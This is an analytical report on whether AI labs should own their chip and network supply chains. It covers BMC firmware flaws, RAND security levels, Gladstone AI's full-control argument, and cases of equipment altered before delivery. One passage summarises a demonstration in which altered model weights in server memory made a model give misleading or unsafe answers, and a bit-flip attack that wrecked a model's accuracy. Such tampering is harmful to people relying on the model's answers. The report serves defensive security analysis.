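# Owning the Chip and Network Supply Chain as a Security Strategy for AI Labs

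## Where an AI lab's hardware comes from and what owning it would mean

AI labs train and run large AI models. Frontier labs, which train the most capable current models, do this in data centres with thousands of accelerators. These are chips built for AI computation, such as Nvidia's GPUs or Google's TPUs. The labs buy or rent most of this equipment. Other companies across Asia, Europe and North America design the chips, manufacture them, join them to memory, mount them in servers and wire the servers together.

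Security specialists worry about this arrangement because a hostile state that cannot get into a lab may be able to get into one of its suppliers, or stop that supplier from delivering. One proposed remedy is vertical integration, in which an organisation owns or directs successive stages of its supply, and some writers hold that only full control is safe. How well this works depends on the stage of supply, the threat, and what "owning" means.

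### From design to data centre

The most common AI servers use Nvidia accelerators. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), the five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips by late 2025. Nvidia's chips made up about half the units sold and over 66% of the AI computing capacity in use.

The server begins as a design in California. Nvidia's engineers decide what the chip must do, write a detailed model of its logic, and use specialised software to turn that model into a physical layout. According to *How AI Chips Are Made*, by the think tank IAPS, this process takes a year or longer at firms with tens of thousands of employees, and designers often license ready-made blocks of circuitry from other vendors instead of drawing everything themselves. The design software also comes from outside suppliers, which include Cadence, Synopsys and Siemens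 and are mostly American, according to the technology news site Wccftech.

The layout then goes to a foundry, a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs. For nearly all leading AI chips, that foundry is TSMC, which has most of its plants in Taiwan and is investing in others in Arizona, Japan and Germany. Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD all use TSMC, so a lab that switches from Nvidia to one of the others still depends on it. TSMC builds the circuits on silicon wafers in hundreds of steps, using machines it buys from other companies. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the most complex of these machines, which print the finest patterns with extreme ultraviolet light. Huawei is the main exception. US export controls restricted its access to TSMC, and it now builds its Ascend chips through a separate manufacturing chain. Epoch AI estimates that they made up roughly 6% of AI chips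 in 2025.

A processor also needs very fast memory beside it, and this is the most expensive part of an AI chip. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make most of it. They ship it to TSMC for advanced packaging, the step that joins processor and memory into one unit. In late 2025, memory supply was perhaps the tightest limit on how many AI chips the world could produce.

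Less public information is available about the steps after that. Lean SupplAI, a supply-chain software vendor, says on its blog that final testing takes place in Singapore, Taiwan and Korea, and board assembly in China, Mexico, Taiwan and increasingly the United States. A vendor's blog is weak evidence, but the list matches where large contract manufacturers such as Taiwan's Foxconn run plants. Besides the accelerators, the board carries many other parts, including a baseboard management controller (BMC), a small computer that lets operators manage the server remotely even when it is switched off. The BMC and many of the other parts run firmware, the software built into a device beneath its operating system.

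The finished server travels by freight, through carriers and warehouses that neither the maker nor the buyer runs. During this stage, an attacker can intercept the server and alter it before it reaches the buyer, which is called interdiction. At the data centre, technicians mount the server in a rack, connect it and load its software. Often a cloud company, rather than the lab, then operates it for years.

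The servers can't be used for large models until a network connects them. Switches carry traffic between machines inside the building, and routers carry it to other sites and to the internet. Over all but the shortest distances, data travels as light through glass fibre, and a small transceiver at each end converts between electrical signals and light. Nvidia, Cisco and Arista sell data-centre switches, and Broadcom designs the chips inside many of them. Coherent in the United States and Innolight in China are large makers of transceivers. Switches and routers run complex software that their makers keep updating for as long as the product is supported, so the buyer relies on the maker long after delivery.

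Few buyers can see this whole chain. In Plexal and GCSCC's *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2026), a British study with Oxford University's cyber security centre, 78% of workshop participants said their organisations had limited or partial visibility of their AI supply chains. The survey behind the study had only 18 respondents, from fields such as finance, transport and defence, so the figure is weak evidence about frontier labs, but it suggests that organisations commonly know little about their suppliers.

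### Three threats, three harms

An implant is hardware or low-level software that someone secretly adds to a device to spy on it or sabotage it. Compromised network equipment is a switch, router or similar device that an outsider controls, for instance through a software flaw, which doesn't require physical access. Foundry dependence means that a company can get its chips from only one manufacturer, or from manufacturers in only one place. These problems can also cause different harms: theft of a model, corruption of a model, and loss of the hardware to build the next one.

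Theft here means copying the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which gives the thief the model itself. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites a reported training cost of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4, compared with less than half a cent to produce a thousand tokens (roughly 750 words) with a finished model. A thief avoids the training cost and pays only to run the model. Lisa Thiergart, co-lead of an industry group on AI security, pointed out in the talk *Security* (2025) that a thief can also remove the safety training.

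An attacker could use an implant for theft or sabotage. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, which drew on 21 experts, lists tampering before installation among the threats that the industry neglects. It describes parts made in China as especially risky but does not treat parts from elsewhere as safe. But a frontier model's weights run to terabytes, and an attacker who has compromised one component still has to get them out of the building. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) make the general point that real operations usually chain several techniques together. A defender can therefore stop an operation at another step, including steps that don't depend on who made the chip, and any case for owning the chip has to take this into account.

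Network equipment matters most for theft, because data sent out of a connected data centre passes through it. An intruder can also use it to reach and alter other systems. Such tampering has had less attention than theft. In *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*, from the US government's Sandia National Laboratories, Smith and Ingram (2025) warn that an attacker with access to an AI system may prefer to alter the model's parameters, slow it down or make its output unreliable. Thiergart expects the motive for sabotage to grow as rivals catch up. A state whose own models are as good has little reason to steal, but a strong reason to set the other side back by weeks or months at a decisive moment.

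A lab that depends on a foundry mainly risks losing its supply of new chips. An embargo, a blockade or an earthquake could stop deliveries, but it would not leak model weights or disable the machines the lab already has. Epoch AI found a median of 3.9 years between the release of a leading AI chip and the publication of the last frontier model trained on it, so a lab cut off from new chips would probably fall behind the frontier over a few years rather than immediately. Someone could in principle also tamper with chips at a foundry. Inspection helps against that, while a second factory or a stockpile helps against a cut-off.

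Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted experts who thought almost any attacker could feasibly attack through the software supply chain. The experts judged the hardware supply chain much harder for weak attackers to compromise, since this takes physical access, relationships with manufacturers or a long-standing presence. Hardware implants are mainly a concern for organisations that expect a capable state to target them.

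### The RAND security levels

A 2024 study by RAND, the American research institute, provides the usual scale for how strong an attacker a lab can withstand. It defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the kind of operation a system at each level can probably stop. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it. The table lists the attacker at each level, the rough size of the operation, and one hardware or supplier measure that RAND adds at that level.

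| Level | Attacker | Comparable operation | Added measure on hardware or suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Modern devices with a root of trust |
| SL2 | Professional hackers, opportunistic attempts | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Review of vendors' security |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million | Suppliers' security to match the lab's own |
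| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, one year, up to $10 million | Code audit of all device hardware |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion | Strict limits on who may supply hardware |

A root of trust is a component with its identity and code fixed in hardware, against which the machine checks everything else.

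Ownership appears only in the last row. RAND's example of a strict limit at SL5 is hardware "only developed internally or by an extremely reliable source", so in-house development is one of two acceptable options. RAND's study covers only the theft or copying of weights, not the integrity or availability of models, so a lab could in theory reach SL5 and still suddenly lose its supply of chips. The SL5 Standard, a draft that Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) built on RAND's top level, does include integrity and availability among its aims.

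The experts behind the scale agreed about the lower levels but disagreed about the upper ones. Some thought the SL3 measures were enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. In 2024, RAND itself judged that SL5 was not yet possible, but RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) described SL5 facilities that could be built today with proven technology. RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. They would have fixed software and limited outside connections, and they would only run models that are already trained, so a lab could not use them to train its next model securely.

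Public estimates put the labs well short of that. In May 2025 Thiergart guessed that most frontier labs were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4 and some much lower. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, a forum post reviewing the companies' own statements, found Google DeepMind's claim to SL2 credible and placed OpenAI slightly above that level. The most recent estimate comes from a Financial Times report of December 4, 2026 on security reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Faisal (2026), *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, two people familiar with the matter put both companies at or just below SL3. These estimates are informed opinion, some of it anonymous, but they mostly fall between SL2 and SL3. A lab in that range can probably stop opportunistic hackers, may not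 stop a well-organised crime syndicate, and cannot count on keeping out a determined state.

### Four meanings of ownership

People who say a lab should "own the stack" may mean that it should design its components, manufacture them, operate them, or hold legal or financial control over the companies that make them. Each of these protects against something different, and very few companies do all four for any advanced product.

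A company that designs a chip has a say in its security features and knows what the chip should contain. Google is in this position with its TPUs, and several labs are now developing their own chips. Designing a chip doesn't give a company direct control over what the factory produces, and it doesn't improve supply, since Google still has to wait for TSMC to make its chips, as TSMC's other customers do.

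Manufacturing addresses the supply problem more directly. Some companies design, fabricate and package chips in-house; MacroPolo's *Inside an AI Chip* gives Intel and Samsung as examples. Even these companies rely on outside suppliers. Intel, for instance, gets its ultraviolet lithography machines from ASML. TSMC, by contrast, manufactures other companies' designs at enormous scale, so it and its customers depend on each other.

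Operating the equipment means deciding who may enter the building, what software the machines run, when to update the firmware and what to watch on the network. A lab can do all this with hardware it had no part in making. It can also hand the job to a cloud provider, but its security then depends partly on the provider's staff and practices. For threats that arise after delivery, such as a flaw in a router's software, good operation probably matters more than having made the router.

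Legal or financial control means holding shares or board seats, or buying a supplier outright. An owner can replace the supplier's managers, put its own orders first and block a sale to a rival. But it does not automatically know what is on a circuit board, and it is still subject to the law of the country where the factory is. Control is also possible without ownership. The US government, for example, used export rules to restrict Huawei's access to TSMC.

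Companies stop at one or two of the four in large part because of cost. Chips and the computing time to run them already account for 54% to 62% of total spending at the leading AI companies for which Epoch AI could find a breakdown. TSMC spreads the cost of its plants across phone makers and chip designers worldwide, whereas a lab that owned a foundry might be the foundry's only customer. The other obstacle is know-how, which takes a long time to acquire even with plenty of money. Nvidia has never built a factory to make its AI chips, though it earns more revenue from them than any other designer.

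## The argument for full control: Gladstone AI's 2025 report

*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) reports the view that, despite these obstacles, only full control of the supply chain can guarantee security. Jeremie and Edouard Harris are brothers at Gladstone AI, a firm that advises the US government on AI security. They asked how a government-backed project could build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at all tasks, without China stealing or crippling it. Over the course of a year, they interviewed more than 100 specialists, including intelligence officers, lab researchers and data-centre builders, and toured a large AI data centre with former special forces soldiers.

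Perrigo reports in *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* that the brothers said an unredacted copy had circulated in the Trump White House. The public version has many passages blacked out. It takes no side on whether the United States should start such a project, and it doesn't propose that labs buy foundries. The brothers have national control in mind, with factories in the United States or allied countries. But if their argument is right, it applies to any lab that expects a capable state to target it.

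### From Chinese parts to full control

Besides chips, a data centre needs transformers, generators, backup power supplies, cables and cooling equipment. Chinese manufacturers make many of the components, including some that nobody else makes. Harris and Harris think China could use these components for spying or sabotage, and they cite reports of hidden electronics in Chinese-made transformers. They also worry that China, which is building its own AI data centres, could quietly send scarce parts there first. American buyers would then notice only longer delivery times.

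The brothers think that screening equipment on arrival helps catch tampering, but is inadequate against a state that controls large parts of the supply chain. Their sources told them of ways to tamper with components for surveillance or destruction. The brothers redacted the descriptions of these techniques, but the context implies that inspectors can't reliably detect them.

The conclusion comes from an unnamed former intelligence official, who told the brothers that the only guaranteed defence was "full control of the supply chain from mineral extraction to final assembly", and then of installation, for every component. The official reasoned that if superintelligence is going to be a weapon of mass destruction, its builders have to meet the same standard as the builders of other such weapons.

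Harris and Harris clearly have some sympathy for this view, but they add that perfect security is impossible and that a project in a race has to trade security against speed. Elsewhere they set a lower goal of making attacks traceable enough that the United States could credibly threaten to retaliate, and a country can pursue that goal without controlling any mines.

The redactions are understandable, since the details could help an attacker. But because of them, outside readers have to trust unnamed sources for the central claim about inspection.

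### The BMC and the company behind most of them

The brothers' most detailed example is the BMC, the server's remote-management computer. It tracks temperature, voltage and memory errors, installs firmware updates and can restart a machine that has crashed. Without it, technicians would have to walk to each server. DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese technology newspaper, reported in May 2026 that the number of these chips per rack was rising to 120.

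To do this work, the BMC needs more access than almost any other part of the server. It runs independently of the operating system, often outside the usual security monitoring, and can change settings that take effect before the operating system starts. An intruder who controls it may therefore keep access even after a complete reinstallation of the server's software. NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* warns that a compromised BMC can give an attacker lasting, hidden access to a whole fleet of machines.

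Harris and Harris call BMCs a "soft underbelly" and are alarmed that one Taiwanese company, ASPEED, makes 70% of them. The figure is fairly well supported. Taipei Times (2024) reported the same share of the world market that November, and in March 2026 DIGITIMES still described the company as dominant. The two 70% figures may come from the same source, so they may not be independent confirmation, but nobody seems to dispute that ASPEED leads by a wide margin.

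The word "makes" is inaccurate, though, because ASPEED designs chips and pays foundries to manufacture them. Taipei Times (2025) reported that TSMC would produce ASPEED's newest BMC, the AST2700. The main example is therefore a chip designed and manufactured by Taiwanese companies, and it doesn't illustrate the claim that key parts come from a rival's factories. The brothers fear infiltration here. They expect that ASPEED is already a target for Chinese intelligence, which is plausible because its chips are in every Nvidia DGX server. But their published discussion of BMCs contains no evidence that anyone has tampered with an ASPEED chip.

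### What researchers have shown about BMCs and AI servers

Most of the public evidence on BMCs concerns programming mistakes rather than sabotage. Nvidia's offensive security team, which attacks the company's own products to find flaws before outsiders do, examined a BMC firmware package used in many data-centre servers. Without access to the source code, the team found 18 vulnerabilities and wrote nine working exploits, which are programs that use a flaw to break in. It also found that the firmware lacked protections that are standard in modern software. The work dates back at least to *Breaking BMC*, a 2023 talk at the hacker conference DEF CON. Nvidia gave the vendor the details it needed to issue patches.

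That vendor was American Megatrends, a US company, and an attacker could have exploited its faulty code without tampering with the supply chain.

Attackers have since used another flaw in the same company's firmware. GCVE, a public vulnerability database, links to reports from June 2025 that the US cybersecurity agency CISA had confirmed the attacks. Staff at Eclypsium, the security company that discovered the flaw, believed it was the first BMC vulnerability on CISA's list of those known to be exploited. TechSpot's *Critical flaw in AMI's MegaRAC firmware puts thousands of servers at risk* names Nvidia, AMD, Supermicro and Huawei among the manufacturers that use the firmware, so a lab could switch server makers and keep the same weakness.

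Eclypsium later studied how compromising the underlying machine could affect an AI model. In *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (2026), the company announced a demonstration it had carried out with Nvidia. The researchers changed a model's weights and then compared its answers. According to a Taipei news report, *AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人 報告示警危險回覆影響國安* (何, 2026), the tampering raised the probability a model assigned to a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. In another test, an altered model advised a patient with chest pain to stay at home instead of seeking care immediately.

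Operators can check that a model's files are genuine before they load them, but the weakness Eclypsium identified arises after loading. Its researchers describe an "integrity gap" between the model that passed the checks and the copy that is producing answers (International Business Times, *AI Models Could Be Compromised Into Delivering Misinformation, Research Finds*, 2026). Eclypsium told reporters that an attack could take less than a minute, that users would notice nothing, and that other makers' hardware was also exposed. It briefed the National Security Agency and CISA, and two independent hardware security experts reportedly endorsed the findings.

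Nvidia's spokesperson replied that the industry already knew about such scenarios and that strong memory protections block this route. Both companies could be right, because these protections only help operators who use them.

Both companies also have security products to sell. Eclypsium (2025) markets a monitoring product for AI data-centre hardware, and it joined Nvidia's programme for startups in December 2025. Nvidia announced a new security platform around the time of the demonstration. These interests are a reason for caution about how common or easy such attacks would be in a well-run data centre. They don't make the result wrong, however, and a chip maker has some reason not to exaggerate the weakness of its own systems.

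The attacker in the demonstration starts with deep access to the machine, which could have come from a planted component, an unpatched bug or a dishonest administrator. Controlling the supply chain would make only the planted component less likely.

### Why ownership doesn't guarantee clean hardware

The brothers' claim that inspection can miss tampering is well supported. NYU Tandon's *Brooklyn researchers warn AI can be weaponized to plant flaws* reports that the engineering school's researchers found that chatbots can produce hidden flaws in chips, which it calls undetectable. The American Megatrends firmware had spread across the industry with 18 vulnerabilities, so buyers' checks had evidently missed a good deal. But the case also shows how much skilled inspectors can find when they are paid to look, even without the source code.

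It doesn't follow that ownership prevents tampering. An owner can read the design files, vet the staff, restrict who enters the factory and compare the finished product with the intended design. This makes tampering harder and inspection more effective, but the owner still has to inspect. If a dishonest employee alters a part in a way that no inspection can detect, the owner won't detect it either. The argument therefore undermines itself, because the more tampering escapes all inspection, the less an owner can guarantee about its own factory.

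Harris and Harris supply much of the evidence for worrying about insiders. They think Chinese intelligence has "almost certainly" penetrated every leading US lab and has probably infiltrated TSMC heavily. A former OpenAI researcher told them about a vulnerability that would have let any employee copy model weights out of the company unnoticed. OpenAI told Perrigo that the claims appeared outdated. Under full control, someone would also have to vouch for miners, chip engineers, assembly workers and truck drivers, which would be hard if labs can't be sure of their own researchers.

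Chip designers have this problem too. Nvidia owns its chip designs outright but still has to worry about the people who can reach them. In *Nvidia Tightens Security Ahead of Jensen Huang's Hearings*, Yildirim (2026) reports that Nvidia announced a new national security team and changes to its security leadership on November 30, 2026, when Congress was about to question its chief executive over a Chinese espionage scandal.

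Honest mistakes are an equal problem for the argument. Hewlett Packard Enterprise develops its own management controller, iLO, instead of relying on ASPEED and American Megatrends, which is roughly the arrangement that vertical integration would produce. Yet a history of BMC research in a Black Hat (2026) conference talk includes an implant that the security firm Amnpardaz found in iLO in 2021, as well as flaws in Dell's equivalent product. An owner still has to find such flaws, though it can then fix them faster than a customer can because it doesn't have to wait for a vendor.

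Some weaknesses come from the physics of the hardware. *How three U of T researchers discovered a GPU vulnerability* (University of Toronto) reports that a team at the university showed an attacker could badly damage a model's accuracy by flipping a single bit in the memory of an Nvidia workstation GPU. *AI's hidden attack surface* (Osborne, 2026) reports that accuracy fell from 80% to 0.1%. Nobody had tampered with the memory beforehand, so a lab that built the same design in its own factory would have the same weakness.

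Full control of supply also does nothing to prevent attacks on the finished building. Harris and Harris claim that a physical attack costing $20,000 to $30,000 could shut a $2 billion data centre for six months or more. They withheld the method at their sources' request. According to one former special forces operator, simple, cheap additions to the site would block the lowest-cost versions of the attack, which would make them a far better use of a security budget than a foundry.

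The remaining problem is time, because the brothers expect that moving supply chains to America or its allies would take years, yet they think work on a secure data centre might have to start within months. They add that if superintelligence arrived within about two years, the United States probably already had enough AI chips to train it. Those chips came through the existing supply chain, so in their fastest scenario the project would run on hardware that nobody had fully controlled.

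In a footnote, Harris and Harris mention computing schemes that might let a project use some components safely even after certain kinds of tampering. If these schemes work, full control isn't the only defence, and developing them may do more for security than buying suppliers.

### What the brothers recommend

The recommendations are more modest than the official's standard. Harris and Harris want the United States to onshore as much production as possible of critical parts such as transformers, power supplies, cables, and networking and cooling equipment, and to expand advanced chip packaging at home. To get factories built, they suggest purchase guarantees, in which the government commits to buying a certain amount so that manufacturers can risk the investment.

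The brothers propose developing, with help from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, a simple and securely sourced replacement for ASPEED's BMCs that outsiders can easily audit. Until then, they say buyers should insist that suppliers disclose where their BMCs come from, and should require more than one supplier, including for the firmware. They admit that these steps would be major and expensive.

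Supplier diversity is already growing a little. Liu (2026), in *Nuvoton expects BMC shipments to expand in 2027 as CSPs, startups join*, reports that ASPEED's rival Nuvoton is gaining cloud companies and startups as customers. But Nuvoton is also Taiwanese, so it would help as a second supplier if ASPEED had a fire or was infiltrated by a spy, but probably not if China blockaded Taiwan. Gladstone AI was right to include firmware, since BMC chips from two different companies may run code from the same vendor.

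There has also been some progress on auditing. The brothers complained that ASPEED's newer BMCs contained open-source processor cores that had received little security scrutiny. ASPEED (2026) has since shown a line of products built on Caliptra, an open-source root-of-trust design. Outside experts can examine that design, which partly meets what the brothers wanted from a replacement, but ASPEED's announcement is not a substitute for an audit of the finished chip.

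A lab can act on some of this without owning a supplier or waiting for a government. It can ask its server makers whose BMC chips and firmware they use. NVIDIA gives buyers similar advice, and also recommends keeping BMCs on an isolated network, installing patches quickly and watching for unexpected firmware changes.

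## Equipment altered before delivery: Cisco routers, Crypto AG and the 2024 pagers

Harris and Harris published no evidence that anyone had tampered with a BMC, but states have certainly tampered with other equipment before it reached the buyer. The best-documented operations are American, German and Israeli. These countries may not be the ones that do this most, because leaks and accounts from former officers have exposed their services far more than China's or Russia's. The US National Security Agency (NSA) altered network equipment in transit, two intelligence services bought a supplier, and Israel set up a false one. Enough is public about all three cases to ask whether the buyers would have been safer if they had owned more of their supply chain.

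### The NSA and exported network equipment

In 2010, the head of the NSA's Access and Target Development team described the practice in *Stealthy Techniques Can Crack Some of SIGINT's Hardest Targets*, an article for the agency's internal news site. (SIGINT is signals intelligence, the interception of communications.) The agency and its partners intercepted servers, routers and other network devices on their way to foreign targets and took them to a secret location. There, staff from Tailored Access Operations, the NSA's hacking unit, installed implants called beacons, repacked the devices and sent them on to the buyer. A beacon contacts its operators once the device is running, so they know they can access it.

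The manager called these interdictions some of the unit's most productive operations, because they put access points inside hard-to-reach networks in advance. One of the article's two photographs showed people carefully opening a box with Cisco's name on it, and the other showed a "load station" used to install the implant.

The article's example was the Syrian Telecommunications Establishment, the state telephone company. The NSA intercepted devices that the company had ordered for its internet backbone and altered them before delivery. Several months later, a beacon implanted in the equipment connected back to the NSA. The operators then found that Syria's mobile phone network, which the NSA had never broken into, ran over the same backbone. This let the agency automatically collect records of who called whom and where the callers were. It also got into other mobile networks in the region,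 where access to one switch gave it the content of calls.

The NSA's account of these results is probably accurate in outline, because the manager who wrote it did so in a secret document for colleagues, some of whom could have checked it. But it is the only evidence for the results, and managers like to advertise their successes.

The public learned of the practice because Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, gave the article to journalists. Greenwald (2014) wrote in *How the NSA tampers with US-made internet routers*, an extract from the book *No Place to Hide*, that the NSA "routinely" received or intercepted exported devices and resealed them with a factory seal. "Routinely" is Greenwald's word, and the manager gave no figures. The NSA text released in May 2014 also omitted the Syrian company's name and everything the agency had gained there. Those details came out in 2015, at least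 four and a half years after the operation, when the German magazine Der Spiegel published a less redacted version. Nothing public suggests that the Syrians had found the implant themselves by then.

### Cisco's response

Cisco's top lawyer, Mark Chandler, denied that the company weakened its products for any government, including the United States, according to Techdirt's *Cisco Goes Straight To The President To Complain About The NSA*. Nobody with access to the leaked documents has claimed that it did. Hesseldahl (2014), in *In Letter to Obama, Cisco CEO Complains About NSA Allegations*, noted that the leaked material contained no accusation that Cisco had cooperated, and that nobody had independently verified the photographs.

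On May 15, 2014, two days after the book came out, Cisco's chief executive John Chambers wrote to President Obama, warning that the interceptions, if the reports were true, would undermine confidence in the whole American technology industry. He asked for "rules of the road" that would protect national security without damaging global commerce (Scuiletti, 2014, *Cisco CEO asks Obama to curb NSA surveillance*). At a conference that week, according to Network Computing, he went further and proposed that countries agree not to interfere with the supply chain.

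Cisco had a commercial reason to complain. Silicon UK's *Cisco’s Chambers Writes To Obama Over NSA Spying* reported that the company had just told investors that customers in some developing economies were delaying purchases because of the NSA scandal. In *Cisco Shipping Equipment to Fake Addresses to Foil NSA Interception*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2015) wrote that people had not begun to understand the long-term damage to the US technology industry.

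By March 2015, Cisco's security chief, John Stewart, had told a panel in Melbourne that the company would ship equipment for its most worried customers to addresses unconnected to them. An agency that wanted to alter one customer's router would then have to alter every router or guess which one to alter. The Register's *Cisco posts kit to empty houses to dodge NSA chop shops* (2015) reports that some customers collected their equipment in person from a distributor.

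CIO's *To avoid NSA, Cisco gear gets delivered to strange addresses* (2015) reports Stewart as saying that Cisco no longer controls a box once it hands it to DHL or FedEx. A patient and capable team would probably succeed at least once, though the risk for most customers was low. When asked whether Cisco had ever identified strange hardware in its products, Stewart said it couldn't, because only the NSA would know for sure. Cisco had looked for spy chips in its routers and found none, but its engineers did not know what they were looking for.

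The NSA has never disclosed how many devices it altered, which manufacturers' products it used besides the one in the photograph, whether any delivery company helped, or whether it still alters equipment before delivery. The article does not name the maker of the Syrian equipment, so it may not have been Cisco.

### Other operations in the Snowden documents

The Intercept's *Everybody Does It* reviewed the material on supply chains in Snowden's documents, which were written between 2007 and 2013. Several of the documents are relevant to whether a buyer can avoid altered equipment by choosing a different country's products.

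A slide from 2013 described an NSA operation against a network for classified internet phone calls. The agency studied in detail how the unnamed target bought its hardware, then intercepted its order from a manufacturer in China at an "overseas location" and added beacons to the equipment. Avoiding American suppliers therefore did not protect this buyer. The NSA expected its knowledge of the target's purchasing to produce further opportunities. In another presentation, officials called some 80 sites in US diplomatic buildings a "home field advantage" abroad and mentioned supply-chain opportunities there.

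American allies ran similar operations. According to an internal wiki for US intelligence staff, the French foreign intelligence service delivered computers and fax machines to Senegal's security services from 2002, and by 2004 could access everything those machines processed. The source had only indirect access, so this case is less certain than the Syrian one. According to the same wiki page, which did not name the targets, Germany's service had set up front companies by 2005 to gain access to computer components.

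American officials had much vaguer knowledge of their rivals' operations. In a joint 2009 assessment, the US intelligence agencies judged that China was "probably" conducting supply-chain operations and that Russia was able to. They admitted that they lacked the access and technology to detect such operations reliably. A page from 2012 listed certain versions of start-up firmware from American Megatrends, the BMC firmware vendor, and one other company as "currently compromised". But this may only mean that American spies knew of vulnerabilities in those versions. American Megatrends replied that the information concerned platforms that predated current protections.

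These operations seem to be rare. The NSA used them to reach "isolated or complex networks", and ordinary hacking was enough for most other targets. Trammell Hudson, a researcher who had found serious firmware flaws in Apple laptops, was puzzled that so few firmware attacks had come to light. Hudson thought that either the industry was bad at detecting them or agencies kept them for a few carefully chosen targets. A frontier lab has reason to worry about both possibilities. Its most sensitive systems are increasingly isolated, and an agency might consider it worth the trouble. US intelligence staff put supply-chain attacks first among the threats to air-gapped computers, which have no connection to outside networks.

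### Crypto AG: the spies who owned the supplier

Intercepting parcels takes effort for every shipment, while an agency that owns the supplier can weaken the whole product line and sell it to its targets.

Crypto AG, based near Zug in Switzerland, made encryption machines for more than 120 governments. *The intelligence coup of the century* (Miller, 2020), a Washington Post investigation with the German broadcaster ZDF, revealed that the CIA and West German intelligence had secretly owned the company. It drew on an internal CIA history from 2004 and an oral history by the German intelligence service, the BND. Officials in both countries declined to comment but did not dispute that the documents were genuine. The Swiss government also treated the joint ownership as fact in its formal reply to a parliamentary inquiry (Bundesrat, 2021).

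The takeover was gradual. In 1951 the company's founder, Boris Hagelin, made a handshake deal with American intelligence to sell the best machines only to countries that Washington approved, and the Americans would compensate the company for lost sales, according to *For decades, CIA read encrypted communications of allies and adversaries*, the Daily Herald's reprint of the investigation. In 1967 Crypto launched an electronic model whose inner workings the NSA had designed. Three years later the CIA and the BND bought the company in equal shares for about $5.75 million. A Liechtenstein law firm hid their ownership behind shell companies and bearer shares, which belong to whoever holds the certificate and require no registered name. Only one member of the new board knew of the CIA's involvement.

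The BND feared exposure and sold its half to the CIA in 1993 for $17 million. The CIA ran Crypto until 2018, when it sold the assets.

Crypto always made at least two versions of its products, a secure one for friendly governments and a weakened one for everyone else. In 1981 its biggest customers were, in order, Saudi Arabia, Iran, Italy, Indonesia, Iraq, Libya, Jordan and South Korea. The Vatican, Argentina, India and Pakistan also bought from it. At times its machines accounted for roughly 40% of the foreign government messages that the NSA decoded. During the Iran-Iraq War of the 1980s, American agencies intercepted more than 19,000 Iranian messages sent through Crypto machines, and according to the CIA history, 80 to 90% of Iran's traffic was readable. The Soviet Union and China never bought from Crypto because they suspected its ties to the West.

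### How the secret survived its leaks

Crypto's customers had many warnings. In 1977 the company fired Peter Frutiger, an engineer who had travelled to Damascus to deal with complaints and had apparently fixed the weaknesses in Syria's machines without permission. The NSA noticed when Syrian diplomatic messages suddenly became unreadable. Argentina suspected its machines after losing the Falklands War in 1982. Crypto sent its scientific adviser, who was working with the CIA, to Buenos Aires to say that the NSA had probably cracked a different, outdated device, and Argentina kept buying. After a bombing in West Berlin in 1986, President Reagan revealed so much about Libya's messages that Iran began to doubt its own equipment.

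Iran acted on those doubts only in 1992, when it arrested a Crypto salesman, Hans Bühler, and held him for nine months. Bühler had known nothing about the owners or the weaknesses. After returning home, he talked to the press, and a former engineer appeared anonymously on Swiss television. In 1995 the Baltimore Sun described the NSA's dealings with the company. At least six countries cancelled or suspended their contracts, but Iran resumed its purchases almost immediately.

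The Swiss authorities had better opportunities than any customer to examine Crypto AG's machines, but still did not establish whether they had been tampered with. According to GPDel's *Fall Crypto AG* (2020), an inquiry by the Swiss parliament's intelligence oversight committee, Crypto's former head of research told the federal police in 1977 that German and American intelligence owned the firm and had it build in weaknesses. The army's signals office recommended examining a machine that Crypto had sold abroad, but took until 1982 to get one. A year later it reported that the circuits did not quite match the manual, which was suspicious, but that it could neither prove nor rule out tampering.

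The police tried again in 1994, interviewing Bühler and 20 other people connected with the company, but gave up in 1995 without establishing who owned it. The Swiss foreign intelligence service had known the owners' identity since autumn 1993 but kept it from the police and from its own minister. Swissinfo reports that the service later worked with the Americans to gather intelligence through Crypto.

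Full exposure therefore came 50 years after the purchase. It took leaked internal histories, because repeated suspicion and a laboratory examination had not been enough. The agencies wanted weaknesses that would pass the usual tests and look like mistakes if found. This is a serious problem for buyers who rely on inspection, because even an inspector who finds a flaw may be unable to tell whether it was deliberate.

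The case also complicates the argument for ownership. The CIA and the BND owned Crypto and controlled its hiring, designs and sales, but an employee still changed the product without their knowledge. In 1978 the company hired a gifted engineer, Mengia Caflisch, over objections from NSA officials, who thought she was "too bright to remain unwitting". Caflisch designed an encryption method that the NSA feared it couldn't break, and the factory had built 50 machines with it before managers noticed. The company sold those machines to banks and went back to the weak design.

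### The pagers in Lebanon

On September 17, 2024, thousands of pagers exploded across Lebanon, and some in Syria. Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group and political party, had issued them to its members because it feared that Israel could track their mobile phones. Walkie-talkies exploded the next day. Lebanon's health ministry counted at least 37 dead over the two days, including two children, and about 3,000 injured, many of whom lost fingers or their sight. In November, Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, acknowledged approving the operation.

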